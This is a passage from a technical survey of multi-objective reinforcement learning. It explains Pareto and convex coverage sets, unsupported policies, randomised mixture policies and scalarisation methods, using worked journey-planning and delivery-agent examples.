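Measuring more objectives is the obvious way to guard against omissions, but it makes the Pareto set larger. The set can be very large even with two objectives. Röpke describes a delivery agent that earns (3, 0) for collecting a package and (0, 3) for delivering one, and returns to the same state either way. A deterministic policy without memory can only collect forever or deliver forever, but one with memory can follow any sequence of the two, such as alternating.

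If the discount factor is 0.5 and the task stops after 20 steps, the rewards for collecting are worth 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on. Each of the $2^{20}$ possible sequences gives a different total, just as different binary strings give different numbers. Any gain on one objective is an equal loss on the other, so no sequence dominates another. The Pareto set therefore has 1,048,576 value vectors. Without the time limit, it has infinitely many. Hayes and colleagues note that infinite fronts are common, especially when policies may randomise, and Teoh and colleagues warn that the set can become too large to learn.

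### Approximate fronts

A designer can instead accept a tolerance $\tau$. An approximate Pareto front with tolerance $\tau$ is a set that contains, for every vector $\mathbf{v}^*$ on the true front, a vector $\mathbf{v}$ within $\tau$ of $\mathbf{v}^*$ on each objective. Each of the delivery agent's objectives ranges from 0 to almost 6. With a tolerance of 0.06, or 1% of that range, about 50 policies can replace the million.

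Röpke proves an upper bound on the number of search steps, each of which adds at most one policy. Let $k_j$ be the range of objective $j$ divided by $\tau$, rounded up. The number of steps is at most

$$\prod_{j=1}^{d} k_j \;-\; \prod_{j=1}^{d} (k_j - 1)$$

This bound comes from dividing the box of possible values into cubes with side $\tau$. The first product is the total number of cubes. In the worst case, the search visits the largest possible set of cubes in which none lies above another in every direction. Such a set can't have more cubes than the layer along the upper faces of the box, so the second product, which is the number of cubes outside that layer, is subtracted from the first.

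With a tolerance of 1% of the range, the bound is 199 steps for two objectives, 29,701 for three and 3,940,399 for four. It grows polynomially as the tolerance shrinks but exponentially with the number of objectives. Many problems will need far fewer steps than this worst case, but each step is itself a learning problem. Röpke notes that this problem is NP-hard for deterministic policies with memory, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

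What a user loses through the approximation depends on how steep her utility function is. Suppose it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, where distance means the largest difference on any objective:

$$|u(\mathbf{v}) - u(\mathbf{v}')| \leq L \, \max_i |v_i - v'_i|$$

If her utility is increasing, one of her best vectors, $\mathbf{v}^*$, lies on the true front. The approximate front contains a vector $\mathbf{v}$ within $\tau$ of it, so

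$$u(\mathbf{v}) \geq u(\mathbf{v}^*) - L\tau$$

and she loses at most $L\tau$. For a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1, $L$ is 1, so a tolerance of 0.1 costs at most 0.1. For the passenger who multiplies speed by comfort, with both between 0 and 10, $L$ is 20 and the bound is 2. Her actual loss may be much smaller. If a journey worth (3.9, 3.9) replaces B, her utility falls from 16 to 15.21.

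Some increasing functions have no such $L$. A passenger who accepts a journey only if speed and comfort both reach 4 has a utility of 1 for B and 0 for the other three. The exact PCS covers her, but an approximate front may contain the journey worth (3.9, 3.9) instead of B, which leaves her with a utility of 0. A smaller tolerance does not guarantee her more, since a journey worth (3.999, 3.999) also has a utility of 0 for her.

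## Linear utility and the convex coverage set

The delivery agent needed 1,048,576 policies to cover every user with an increasing utility function. If every user trades collected packages against delivered ones at a fixed rate, two policies are enough: always collect and always deliver. All the value vectors lie on one straight line, so a user who cares more about one objective prefers the policy at one end, and a user who weighs both equally is indifferent among them. This reduction is the main attraction of assuming linear utility, but the smaller set can leave out policies preferred by users whose exchange rate changes with what they already have.

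### A constant exchange rate

A linear utility function multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results:

$$u_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i, \qquad w_i > 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i = 1$$

The weights can be assumed to sum to 1, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every score by that number and leaves the ranking unchanged. With two objectives, one weight then determines the other, so a single number fully describes a user's preferences.

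The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between the objectives. The hurried passenger with weights of 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for comfort will give up as much as 2⅓ points of comfort for one point of speed. As Röpke notes, this rate does not depend on how much of each objective she already has. The passenger who multiplies speed by comfort has no fixed rate. Near B = (4, 4) she would trade small amounts one for one, but near A = (10, 1) she would give up about ten times as much speed for the same small gain in comfort.

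Rădulescu and colleagues point out that users with linear utility get the same result whether they apply their utility to each run and then average, or apply it to the average of the runs, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. Other users have to choose between the two.

### The convex coverage set

A convex coverage set (CCS) is a coverage set for all linear utility functions. Writing $\mathrm{CH}(\Pi)$ for the policies that are best at some choice of positive weights, a set $S$ is a CCS if

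$$S \subseteq \mathrm{CH}(\Pi) \quad \text{and} \quad \forall \mathbf{w} \;\; \exists \pi \in S \;\; \forall \pi' \in \Pi, \;\; \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} \geq \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi'}$$

Hayes and colleagues call $\mathrm{CH}(\Pi)$ the convex hull. The name is slightly misleading because in geometry the convex hull of a set of points also includes everything between them, even points that no policy can reach.

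Designers often choose the CCS for speed. In *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-Objective Coordination*, Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek (2015) found that when agents have to coordinate as a team, methods that compute the CCS can handle much larger teams than methods that compute the Pareto coverage set. The assumption of linear utility is still in use. *From Intents to Actions* (2026), on self-managing communication networks, describes the CCS as sufficient when preferences are linear.

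### A test that does not mention weights

Röpke defines the CCS without referring to users. A policy belongs to his set if no convex combination (a weighted average) of the other policies' value vectors dominates its own. B is not in the set because the equal-weight average of A and C, (5.5, 5.5), dominates B's value vector.

A linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly, can search all the blends at once. To test a policy with value vector $\mathbf{p}$ against a finite collection of vectors $\mathbf{v}$ that includes $\mathbf{p}$ itself:

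$$\max_{\lambda,\, s} \; \sum_i s_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{\mathbf{v}} \lambda_{\mathbf{v}} v_i = p_i + s_i \;\text{ for every } i, \quad \sum_{\mathbf{v}} \lambda_{\mathbf{v}} = 1, \quad \lambda_{\mathbf{v}}, s_i \geq 0$$

The numbers $\lambda_{\mathbf{v}}$ are the proportions of the blend, and $s_i$ is the amount by which the blend exceeds $\mathbf{p}$ on objective $i$. The maximum is 0 exactly when no blend dominates $\mathbf{p}$. For B it is 3, because the objective values of every blend of A and C sum to 11 and those of B sum to 8.

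To see why this test agrees with the definition by weights, we can use the fact that every linear programme has a dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value. The dual of this one is

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}:\; w_i \geq 1} \; \max_{\mathbf{v}} \; \mathbf{w} \cdot (\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{p})$$

If the answer is 0, some positive weights rank $\mathbf{p}$ at least as high as every other policy, and dividing these weights by their sum makes them sum to 1. If the answer is positive, then for every choice of positive weights, some other policy beats $\mathbf{p}$. So a policy passes Röpke's test exactly when some linear user would rank it first or tied for first.

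The journey E = (5.5, 5.5) also passes Röpke's test, although {A, C} is a CCS without it. The test therefore finds all of $\mathrm{CH}(\Pi)$, which may be more than the users need. To get the smallest set, the designers can go through the policies one at a time and delete each one that some blend of the remaining policies equals or dominates. Deleting one policy at a time can leave a larger set than necessary for arbitrary utility classes, but not for linear users and a finite collection, because each policy left is then the only best choice at some weights.

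In *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, Bachtler (2026) calls the surviving vectors "extreme-supported" and proves that they include an optimal vector for every choice of weights. (He writes about minimisation, so the signs are reversed.) He also proves that any option that is best under a strict order of priorities is extreme-supported. So in any finite problem, the passenger who puts speed first and uses comfort only to break ties will still find her best option among these vectors, even though she has no exchange rate between speed and comfort.

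### Weights of zero

A passenger who cares only about speed gives comfort a weight of 0. She scores both A and a journey H = (10, 0) at 10, although A dominates H. If the designers allow zero weights, this tie puts H in the undominated set. The dual above excludes H by requiring every weight to be at least 1. Bachtler nevertheless includes zero weights in his theory, since leaving them out would remove the edges of the set of possible weights and make its geometry harder to describe.

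This choice also affects which policies count as supported, meaning Pareto optimal and best for some weighted sum. Bazgan, Ruzika and colleagues (2019), in *The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems*, require all the weights to be positive, while Bachtler allows zeros. Suppose the designers add price as a third objective and all four journeys score 10 on it. A user who cares only about price ranks B joint first, so B is supported in Bachtler's sense, even though the blend of A and C still dominates it. *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points* (2026) reports that the competing definitions coincide for combinatorial problems with two objectives. From here on, a supported policy is one that is best for some strictly positive weights.

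### Why no weight selects B

Let $w$ be the weight on speed, so that $1 - w$ is the weight on comfort. The four journeys then score:

- A: $10w + (1 - w) = 1 + 9w$
- B: $4w + 4(1 - w) = 4$
- C: $w + 10(1 - w) = 10 - 9w$
- D: $3w + 3(1 - w) = 3$

A beats B whenever $w$ is above ⅓, and C beats B whenever $w$ is below ⅔. Together these ranges cover every weight, so B is never the best choice. B comes closest at $w = 0.5$, where A and C both score 5.5 and B scores 4.

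If the journey planner gives the passenger a slider for $w$, she gets A at the speed end. As she moves the slider towards comfort, nothing changes until 0.5, where the recommendation jumps from (10, 1) to (1, 10). No position gives her a compromise, and she could easily conclude that the city doesn't offer one.

B is an unsupported policy. Unsupported solutions are common in discrete problems. *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) notes that they may form the majority of Pareto-optimal solutions in problems with whole-number variables, and according to *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025), their number may grow exponentially with problem size. Both papers concern combinatorial optimisation and do not measure how often learned policies are unsupported. But a finite list of deterministic policies is also a discrete set, and *ParetoChat* (2026), which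 presents a language-model interface for exploring trade-offs, warns that weighted sums can miss such solutions in discrete problems generally. In Deep Sea Treasure, a learner that used weighted sums missed eight of the ten optimal routes.

### Who is lost

The passenger who multiplies speed by comfort scores A, B and C at 10, 16 and 10, so without B she loses 6 of her 16 points, or 37.5%. Another passenger adds the squares of speed and comfort. Her utility is also nonlinear, but she loses nothing without B because she scores A and C at 101 each and B at only 32.

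What separates them is how they rank a blend against its ingredients. A utility function is quasi-convex if it never ranks a blend above both its ends:

$$u\big(\lambda \mathbf{x} + (1 - \lambda)\mathbf{y}\big) \leq \max\{u(\mathbf{x}), u(\mathbf{y})\} \quad \text{for all } \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y} \text{ and } 0 \leq \lambda \leq 1$$

When users have to choose from a finite list of policies, a CCS covers every increasing quasi-convex utility function. The proof takes two steps. Let $S$ be a CCS and $\mathbf{v}$ the value vector of any policy on the list. Some blend $\mathbf{c}$ of the vectors in $S$ is at least as good as $\mathbf{v}$ on every objective. (If there were no such blend, some positive weights would rank $\mathbf{v}$ above everything in $S$, and $S$ would not be a CCS.) Then

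$$u(\mathbf{v}) \leq u(\mathbf{c}) \leq \max_{\mathbf{s} \in S} u(\mathbf{s})$$

The first inequality holds because $u$ is increasing, and the second because it is quasi-convex. The blend $\mathbf{c}$ is only a point on the graph at which we evaluate $u$, so it doesn't have to be an available way to travel.

No wider class of increasing functions has this guarantee in every problem. If $u$ is not quasi-convex, there are two vectors $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ and a convex combination $\mathbf{m}$ of them that the user prefers to both. Consider a problem with only three policies, whose values are $\mathbf{x}$, $\mathbf{y}$ and $\mathbf{m}$. A CCS may leave out $\mathbf{m}$ because it lies on the line segment between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$, and the user then loses the policy she prefers.

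A CCS may therefore fail users who favour balance, such as those for whom the tenth point of speed matters less than the second. Such preferences are not unusual. Röpke explains that economists usually model diminishing returns with a concave function, under which the average of two outcomes is worth at least the average of their utilities.

The convex coverage set can still contain the best policy for a user with nonlinear utility. The passenger who adds the square roots of the scores favours balance, but she still prefers A, with a utility of 4.16, to B, with a utility of 4. If a passenger instead adds the scores raised to some positive power $r$, where a smaller $r$ means a stronger preference for balance, she chooses B over A only when $r$ is below about 0.36. The choice also depends on whether the planner may toss a coin between A and C, because a user who judges policies by their average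 scores could then get (5.5, 5.5).

### How much they can lose

The percentage of utility lost depends on how utility is scaled. If the multiplying passenger reported the square root of her product, she would rank every journey as before, but her loss would be 21% instead of 37.5%. A measure that is the same on both scales is the balanced journey she would consider as good as A. This is (3.16, 3.16), since 3.16 squared is about 10, so losing B is as bad for her as giving up 0.84 points on each objective.

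Her loss can be much larger. Suppose B stays at (4, 4), but A is (10, 0.01) and C is (0.01, 10). An equal mixture of A and C gives (5.005, 5.005), which dominates B, so a CCS still drops B. The passenger scores B at 16 and both A and C at 0.1, so without B she loses 99.4% of her utility. On the steadier measure, she falls from (4, 4) to about (0.32, 0.32). As the 0.01 values approach 0, her proportional loss approaches 100%.

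Bazgan and colleagues show that this is a general weakness when higher values are better. Supported policies may come close to an unsupported one on a single objective, but there is generally no useful limit on how far they fall short on the others. *Using Scalarizations for the Approximation of Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) likewise states that, for any factor, there is a problem in which the supported policies fail to come within that factor.

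When the objectives are costs, by contrast, linear weights can limit how much worse than B the chosen policy is on each objective. Suppose B costs $b_1$ in money and $b_2$ in time, both positive, and lower is better. With weights $1/b_1$ and $1/b_2$, B has a weighted cost of 1 + 1 = 2, so the policy with the lowest weighted cost has a total of at most 2. Neither of its two terms can exceed 2, so it uses at most twice as much money and twice as much time as B. With $p$ objectives the factor is $p$. The argument fails for benefits because the best policy has a total of at least 2 and can reach it on one objective alone, as the extreme version of A does by getting 2.5 from speed and almost nothing from comfort.

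### Linear in what?

Designers can often measure the same thing on more than one scale. Suppose a trip always takes 100 minutes divided by its speed score, so that A takes 10 minutes, B takes 25 and C takes 100. If the designers score the journeys by minus the minutes instead of by speed, different users count as linear. One of them would give up one point of comfort to save ten minutes, so she scores a journey by its comfort minus a tenth of its minutes, which gives 0 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C. Although the journeys have not changed, B is now supported, and it is the best journey for anyone who values a minute at between 0.08 and 0.2 points of comfort.

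Logarithms have a similar effect. Taking the natural logarithm of each entry turns A into (2.30, 0), B into (1.39, 1.39) and C into (0, 2.30). With equal weights, B comes first, because its entries add up to 2.77, against 2.30 for A and C. B stays first for any weight on speed between about 0.40 and 0.60. A linear user with equal weights on this scale ranks the options in the same order as the passenger who multiplies, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

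Applying a strictly increasing function to an objective does not change Pareto dominance, because it never alters which of two journeys is better on that objective. B still dominates D, and no other journey dominates another. Converting minutes to hours or adding a constant also leaves the CCS unchanged, since users can adjust their weights to match, but a nonlinear transformation can change it.

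Bending the objective scales enough can make any Pareto-optimal policy in a finite collection supported. For B, suppose we measure both objectives from 4 and count each point below 4 three times. A gains 6 on speed and loses 9 on comfort, so it scores −3. C also scores −3, D scores −6, and B comes first with 0. The same method works for any other Pareto-optimal vector if the factor is large enough. "All linear users" is therefore an incomplete description of a utility class unless designers also specify what the users are linear in.

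The logarithms above apply to the value vector, after the rewards have been added up. Replacing every reward with its logarithm and training as usual is a different operation, and it can rank a dominated policy first. Suppose one policy earns speed rewards of 5 and 5 in two steps, and another earns 9 and 2, with no difference in comfort. The totals are 10 and 11, so the second policy dominates, but the logarithms of the separate rewards add up to 3.22 and 2.89, which puts the first policy ahead. A reward of 0 also has no logarithm. Applying the logarithm to the totals, like Chebyshev scalarisation, breaks the additivity that standard learning methods rely on. Moving to a scale on which the users are linear may therefore keep B in the set, but it loses much of the convenience that made linear utility attractive.

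### When linearity is justified

Linear utility is easiest to justify when the objectives can be traded on an open market, where a user's utility is typically a sum of prices times quantities. This holds even for a user who prefers balance. Suppose passengers could trade speed for comfort one for one after choosing. The passenger who multiplies speed by comfort should then choose A and trade 4.5 points of speed for comfort. She ends up with (5.5, 5.5), which gives her a utility of 30.25 instead of the 16 she gets from B. For this to work, she must be able to trade in both directions, without large fees, and in amounts too small to move the price. A reservoir operator can sell electricity on these terms but cannot sell flood risk, and a passenger cannot trade away the speed of her train.

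Weights can also be interpreted as probabilities. Hayes and colleagues mention an old observation that a user with linear utility behaves as if only one objective counted and she was unsure which. For example, if 70% of a company's passengers rate a trip only on speed and 30% only on comfort, the trip's average rating is 0.7 × speed + 0.3 × comfort, although this average doesn't measure how satisfied the 30% are.

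Outside such cases, engineers often assume linearity because it is convenient. Hayes and colleagues report that in wind farms, the weights in a sum of power output and mechanical load are commonly based on operators' expertise, although the relation between how the turbines run and their maintenance costs is probably complicated.

### What studies of preferences have found

Röpke writes that empirical studies "consistently" find non-linear preferences, citing work on travel, health, water and farming. This evidence counts against constant exchange rates between objectives, but it is weaker evidence of who would be worse off with a CCS.

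In travel research, models that transform time and cost non-linearly have explained people's choices significantly better than linear models, and have led to different conclusions about transport policies. A common finding is that an extra minute or euro matters less on a trip that is already long or expensive. For example, a traveller may mind ten more minutes less on a 90-minute trip than on a 10-minute one. Such a utility is non-linear but quasi-convex in minus the minutes and minus the euros, so a CCS computed on those scales still contains an optimal policy for her.

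Health economics provides a clearer case of users at risk. Its standard measure, the quality-adjusted life year, multiplies years of life by a quality score between 0 and 1. Three treatments that give ten years at quality 0.1, four years at 0.4, and one year at 1 are worth 1, 1.6 and 1 quality-adjusted years. Their years and quality scores are the values of A, B and C with the second objective divided by ten, so the second treatment never has the highest weighted sum of years and quality, even though it has the most quality-adjusted years. But the formula is a convention for comparing treatments and does not prove that patients would choose this way.

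*Evaluating Tisza River Basin Development Plans Using Multiattribute Utility Theory* (1976) documents how Keeney, Wood and colleagues worked out the utility function of László Dávid, a co-author from the Hungarian water authority. They compared five plans for a river basin in Hungary on twelve attributes, including cost, water shortage and flood protection. When asked to compare gambles, Dávid found a 50–50 chance of a yearly cost of 80 or 110 billion forints as acceptable as a certain cost of 98 billion. With a linear utility, the equivalent certain cost would have been 95 billion.

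The researchers then asked Dávid about two attributes, water shortage and flood protection. The first gamble gave either the best level of both or the worst level of both. The second always gave the best level of one attribute and the worst level of the other. Anyone who scores the attributes separately and adds the scores is indifferent between these gambles. Dávid strongly preferred the second, which guaranteed him a good result on one attribute, so they rejected the additive form and used a multiplicative one.

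This is evidence against linear utility, but the passenger who multiplies would choose the opposite gamble, because a half chance of (10, 10) and a half chance of (1, 1) average 50.5 for her, against 10 for (10, 1) or (1, 10). Taken alone, Dávid's answer suggests that he would rather do very well on one attribute than moderately on both. His view of shortages suggested the opposite, since reducing the shortage from 60% to 30% gave him 62% of the benefit of eliminating it. Answers about gambles also depend on both exchange rates between attributes and attitudes to risk. Somebody who maximises the logarithm of a weighted sum would also accept a guaranteed cost above 95 billion to avoid the gamble, and a CCS covers her if she applies her utility to averages.

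By the researchers' figures, Dávid would have lost nothing by choosing from a CCS. His utility function ranked a Danube canal system first and a pumped-reservoir system second. Of the five plans, the canal system has the lowest chance of a shortage and the reservoirs have the lowest cost. A weighted sum with nearly all its weight on shortage therefore selects the canals, and one with nearly all its weight on cost selects the reservoirs, so any CCS contains both. With twelve attributes and only five plans, a plan can easily be the best on at least one attribute.

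Keeney and colleagues call their utility function preliminary and the work too rough to influence a decision. A small shift of weight from shortage to cost put the reservoirs first. Keeney and Wood (1977) published the same exercise a year later in *Illustrative Example of the Use of Multiattribute Utility Theory*, the version Röpke cites. One official's answers can show that a planner's utility need not be linear, but they cannot show how many planners favour balance strongly enough to need an unsupported policy.

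## How allowing randomised policies changes what is lost

The passenger who multiplies speed by comfort lost 6 of her 16 points when the planner dropped B. This assumes that the planner has to send her the same way every time. Suppose it may instead toss a fair coin before each trip, and follow A on heads and C on tails. Her average result over many trips is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10, 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 10) = (5.5,\ 5.5)$$

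which dominates B. She scores this average at 30.25, nearly twice what B would give her, so she no longer has a reason to miss B.

### Mixture policies

A mixture policy picks one of several policies at random at the start of a run and follows it to the end. If it picks policy $\pi_k$ with probability $\lambda_k$, its value vector is the matching weighted average:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\text{mix}} = \sum_k \lambda_k \mathbf{V}^{\pi_k}$$

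If the planner chooses A with probability $p$ and C otherwise, the passenger gets $(1 + 9p,\ 10 - 9p)$ on average, so the planner can offer every point on the straight line between C and A. Different passengers prefer different values of $p$. A passenger who multiplies speed by the square of comfort does best with $p \approx 0.30$, which gives her (3.67, 7.33) on average. She scores this at 197, compared with 100 for C, her favourite of the four fixed journeys.

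Hayes and colleagues state the general result, which they credit to Peter Vamplew and others in 2009, that if policies may randomise, a convex coverage set (CCS) is enough to construct a Pareto coverage set. The proof uses a fact from the discussion of linear utility. For any available policy with value vector $\mathbf{v}$, some blend $\mathbf{c}$ of the vectors in a CCS is at least as good as $\mathbf{v}$ on every objective. Without randomisation, $\mathbf{c}$ may not be the value of any available policy. With it, the planner can mix the CCS policies in the proportions of the blend to get a policy whose value vector is $\mathbf{c}$. Every user with an increasing utility function likes $\mathbf{c}$ at least as much as $\mathbf{v}$, so she loses nothing by choosing among mixtures of CCS policies, whether or not her utility is quasi-convex. With $d$ objectives, she never needs to mix more than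 $d$ policies.

A short list of policies can therefore replace a very long one. For the delivery agent, randomising between "always collect" and "always deliver" can replace more than a million deterministic policies. Hayes and colleagues note that a finite convex coverage set (CCS) always exists when there are finitely many states and actions, even though randomising creates infinitely many policies.

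But the planner has to offer the mixtures. If its designers compute {A, C} assuming that passengers can mix, but the app lists only A and C, the multiplying passenger is no better off than before.

### The taxonomy

Roijers and colleagues sorted multi-objective problems by the assumed utility class, the kinds of policy users accept, and whether the designers need one policy or several. Hayes and colleagues kept their table and added more scenarios.

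| Utility | Policies needed | Deterministic policies only | Stochastic policies too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One | one deterministic stationary policy | the same |
| Linear | Several | CCS of deterministic stationary policies | the same |
| Increasing | One | one deterministic non-stationary policy | one mixture of two or more deterministic stationary policies |
| Increasing | Several | PCS of deterministic non-stationary policies | CCS of deterministic stationary policies |

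Users with linear utility gain nothing from randomised policies, because a mixture of policies never has a higher weighted sum than the best policy in it. A Pareto coverage set is required only when utility is assumed only to be increasing and policies must be deterministic. If users accept randomised policies, computing the full Pareto front takes far more work than necessary.

The entry "two or more" is slightly too strong. The passenger who adds the squares of speed and comfort has an increasing utility function, but she prefers A or C alone (101 points each) to an even mixture of the two (60.5). A more important limit is that the table omits the optimality criterion. Roijers and colleagues apply utility to the value vector throughout, and the bottom-right cell depends on that choice.

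### Randomising at every step

A mixture policy makes its random choice only once, but most modern learning algorithms train stationary stochastic policies, which can make a new random choice in every state. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality*, proved that these policies reach the same value vectors as mixture policies in discounted tasks with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and no time limit. Under these conditions, the value vectors of all stationary stochastic policies form a convex region, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every Pareto-optimal value vector in the region is therefore optimal for some weighted sum of the objectives.

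To copy a mixture, a stationary policy must account for how often each policy in the mixture visits each state. Suppose A passes through the central station on 90% of its runs and C on 30%. Under an even mixture, A accounts for three quarters of the visits to the station (0.45 out of 0.60), so the stationary policy should take A's action there with probability 0.75, not 0.5. Weighting the actions this way in every state, with later visits discounted like later rewards, reproduces how often the mixture takes each action in each state. The value vectors also match, because they depend only on these frequencies.

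Lu and colleagues present the theorem as a correction. They write that researchers had believed for more than a decade that the region was irregular and that weighted sums therefore missed parts of the front. The correction is fair for stationary stochastic policies, but it is narrower than it sounds. They acknowledge that the result for mixtures was already known and point out that convexity also follows from older work on constrained decision processes. When policies have to be deterministic, the theorem doesn't apply and weighted sums can still miss parts of the front.

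Their running example shows both sides. It has two states with two actions each, $a$ and $b$. In the first state, $a$ gives a reward of (1, 5) and $b$ gives (5, 1). In the second, $a$ gives (10, 1) and $b$ gives (5, 2). After either action, the agent stays or moves to the other state with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.5. The four deterministic stationary policies work out as follows:

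| Action in first state | Action in second state | Value from first state | Value from second state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $a$ | (6.5, 8) | (15.5, 4) |
| $a$ | $b$ | (4, 8.5) | (8, 5.5) |
| $b$ | $a$ | (12.5, 2) | (17.5, 2) |
| $b$ | $b$ | (10, 2.5) | (10, 3.5) |

None of the four deterministic policies dominates another from the first state. But no weights select the policy that always takes $b$, just as none select B in the journey example. If the agent takes $a$ with probability 1/4 and $b$ otherwise in the first state, and always takes $a$ in the second, it gets (11, 3.5), which dominates the (10, 2.5) it gets by always taking $b$.

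The example also illustrates the warning by Roijers and colleagues that a policy can belong in the returned set for one starting distribution and not for another. Among the deterministic policies, "always $b$" is undominated from the first state, but from the second, "always $a$" dominates it, with a value of (15.5, 4) against (10, 3.5). Lu and colleagues prove that if the task is ergodic, which roughly means that the agent keeps returning to every state, the same stationary stochastic policies are Pareto optimal wherever the agent starts.

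### Why tuning the weights still fails

A designer cannot rely on adjusting the weights to find the balanced journey, even though weighted sums can reach every point of the front. The front between A and C is now a straight line, but the best policy still jumps from C to A as the weight on speed passes 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every mixture of A and C scores 5.5, so an algorithm may return any of them, including A or C itself.

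In Lu and colleagues' example, starting from the first state, a weight on the first objective below 1/6 selects (4, 8.5), a weight between 1/6 and 1/2 selects (6.5, 8), and a weight above 1/2 selects (12.5, 2). Stochastic policies make up almost the entire front, but only the weights 1/6 and 1/2 can select them. A designer generally doesn't know these weights, and a rounding error is enough to miss them. Many learning algorithms are also biased towards deterministic policies, which makes them even less likely to return a stochastic one.

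This is harmless for a user with linear utility, since one of the corners is always at least as good for her as any point on the line between them. It hurts users with nonlinear utility, for whom mixing was supposed to make the CCS sufficient. With two policies, designers can easily avoid the problem by giving the passenger a slider for the probability $p$ instead of the weight $w$. It is harder to avoid with many objectives and hundreds of corners, or when designers want a single neural network that takes the weights as input and produces a suitable policy.

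### Making the weights steer

Lu and colleagues' remedy is to bend the flat stretches. They add a bonus for randomness to the reward on every objective:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{R}}(s, a) = \mathbf{R}(s, a) + \alpha\, f\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\,\mathbf{1}$$

Here $f$ is a strongly concave function of the action probabilities, such as their entropy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The factor $\alpha$ scales the bonus, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The bonus makes the front strictly curved, so each choice of weights has exactly one best value vector, which moves only slightly when the weights change slightly.

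To see the effect on the journeys, suppose the planner makes a single choice between A and C and gets an entropy bonus. The best probability of A is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-9(2w - 1)/\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a weight on speed of 0.5 gives $p = 0.5$, a weight of 0.55 gives 0.71, and a weight of 0.6 gives 0.86, so the passenger can now adjust the mix gradually by changing the weight. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a weight of 0.51 gives her A 86% of the time, so the change from C to A is almost abrupt again. With $\alpha = 5$, a passenger who cares only about speed still gets C on 14% of her trips. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. A small bonus leaves the original problem nearly unchanged but makes learning less stable, while a large bonus makes learning more stable but changes the problem more.

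They built the bonus into an algorithm called CAPQL and trained it five times on each of four simulated robots. It earned more than the weighted-sum methods they compared it with, and varied less between runs than the closest of them. On one robot, the largest bonus they tried lowered the final score. They scored every method by the weighted sum of its rewards, and on that measure a corner is always as good as the points beside it. The experiment therefore supports the claim about stability but does not test whether a user who wants a balanced policy can get one.

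Another option is to change the formula that uses the weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* agrees that weighted sums reach the whole front when policies may be stochastic, but argues that they give users too little control. It recommends Chebyshev scalarisation, which judges a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from a reference point. If the reference point is (11, 11) and the planner may mix A and C, a weight of $w$ on speed selects $(11w,\ 11(1 - w))$ for any $w$ between 1/11 and 10/11. A weight of 0.5 gives (5.5, 5.5), and 0.6 gives (6.6, 4.4).

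The worst shortfall is awkward to optimise because a tiny change in the policy can change which objective is worst. The proposed algorithm therefore alternates between updating the policy and a set of intermediate weights. For a given preference, the experience it needs grows roughly with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as much experience. A second version explores the environment only once and can then compute a policy for any number of preferences. The guarantees for both versions are for stochastic policies.

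Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, use a smoothed version of the same idea:

$$u(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{w}) = -\tau \log \sum_{i} \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i (z_i - v_i)}{\tau}\right)$$

As the smoothing parameter $\tau$ shrinks, this approaches the worst shortfall. For discounted tasks with finitely many states and actions, they prove that each choice of positive weights has exactly one optimal value vector, that this vector is Pareto optimal, and that every Pareto-optimal vector is optimal for some weights. If no weight falls below a fixed minimum, the optimal vector also changes at a bounded rate as the weights change. On the line from A to C, with $\tau = 1$ and a weight of 0.6 on speed, the optimum is about (7.0, 4.0), compared with (6.6, 4.4) without smoothing. Both lie on the Pareto front, whereas an entropy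 bonus can pull a policy off it.

The algorithm repeatedly solves an ordinary single-objective problem. In each round, it weights each objective by how much a small increase in that objective would raise the utility, so comfort gets more weight if it is lagging. It also penalises large departures from the previous round's policy. After $k$ rounds, the remaining error in utility is at most proportional to $1/k$.

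In a test with four states and 100 preferences, weighted sums found only the corners of the front. CAPQL found other points but covered the front unevenly, and the new method from Kubo and colleagues spread its answers more widely. They then trained neural-network versions on eight benchmark tasks with discrete actions and ranked six methods. Hypervolume measures how much of the value space the returned policies dominate. On this measure, their method had the best average rank, 1.75, compared with 3.75 for the best rival from other researchers. For expected utility, the averages were 3.12 and 3.38, with error margins of about half a rank, so their method has no clear lead on that measure. The theory covers only the version without neural networks.

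The Chebyshev weights are a way to find a point on the front and need not describe what anybody values. For example, a passenger whose utility is speed multiplied by comfort has no reason to describe her preferences as Chebyshev weights of 0.5. She can still use the weights by moving a slider a little, seeing a slightly different average, and stopping when she likes it.

### When users refuse the coin

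Hayes and colleagues give the example of a reservoir policy with some chance of opening the dam gates and draining all the water onto the town below. They argue that nobody should consider such a policy, however good its other outcomes. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, add that people often prefer deterministic policies because they are easier to interpret and make it easier to hold somebody accountable, and that medicine needs fixed treatment protocols.

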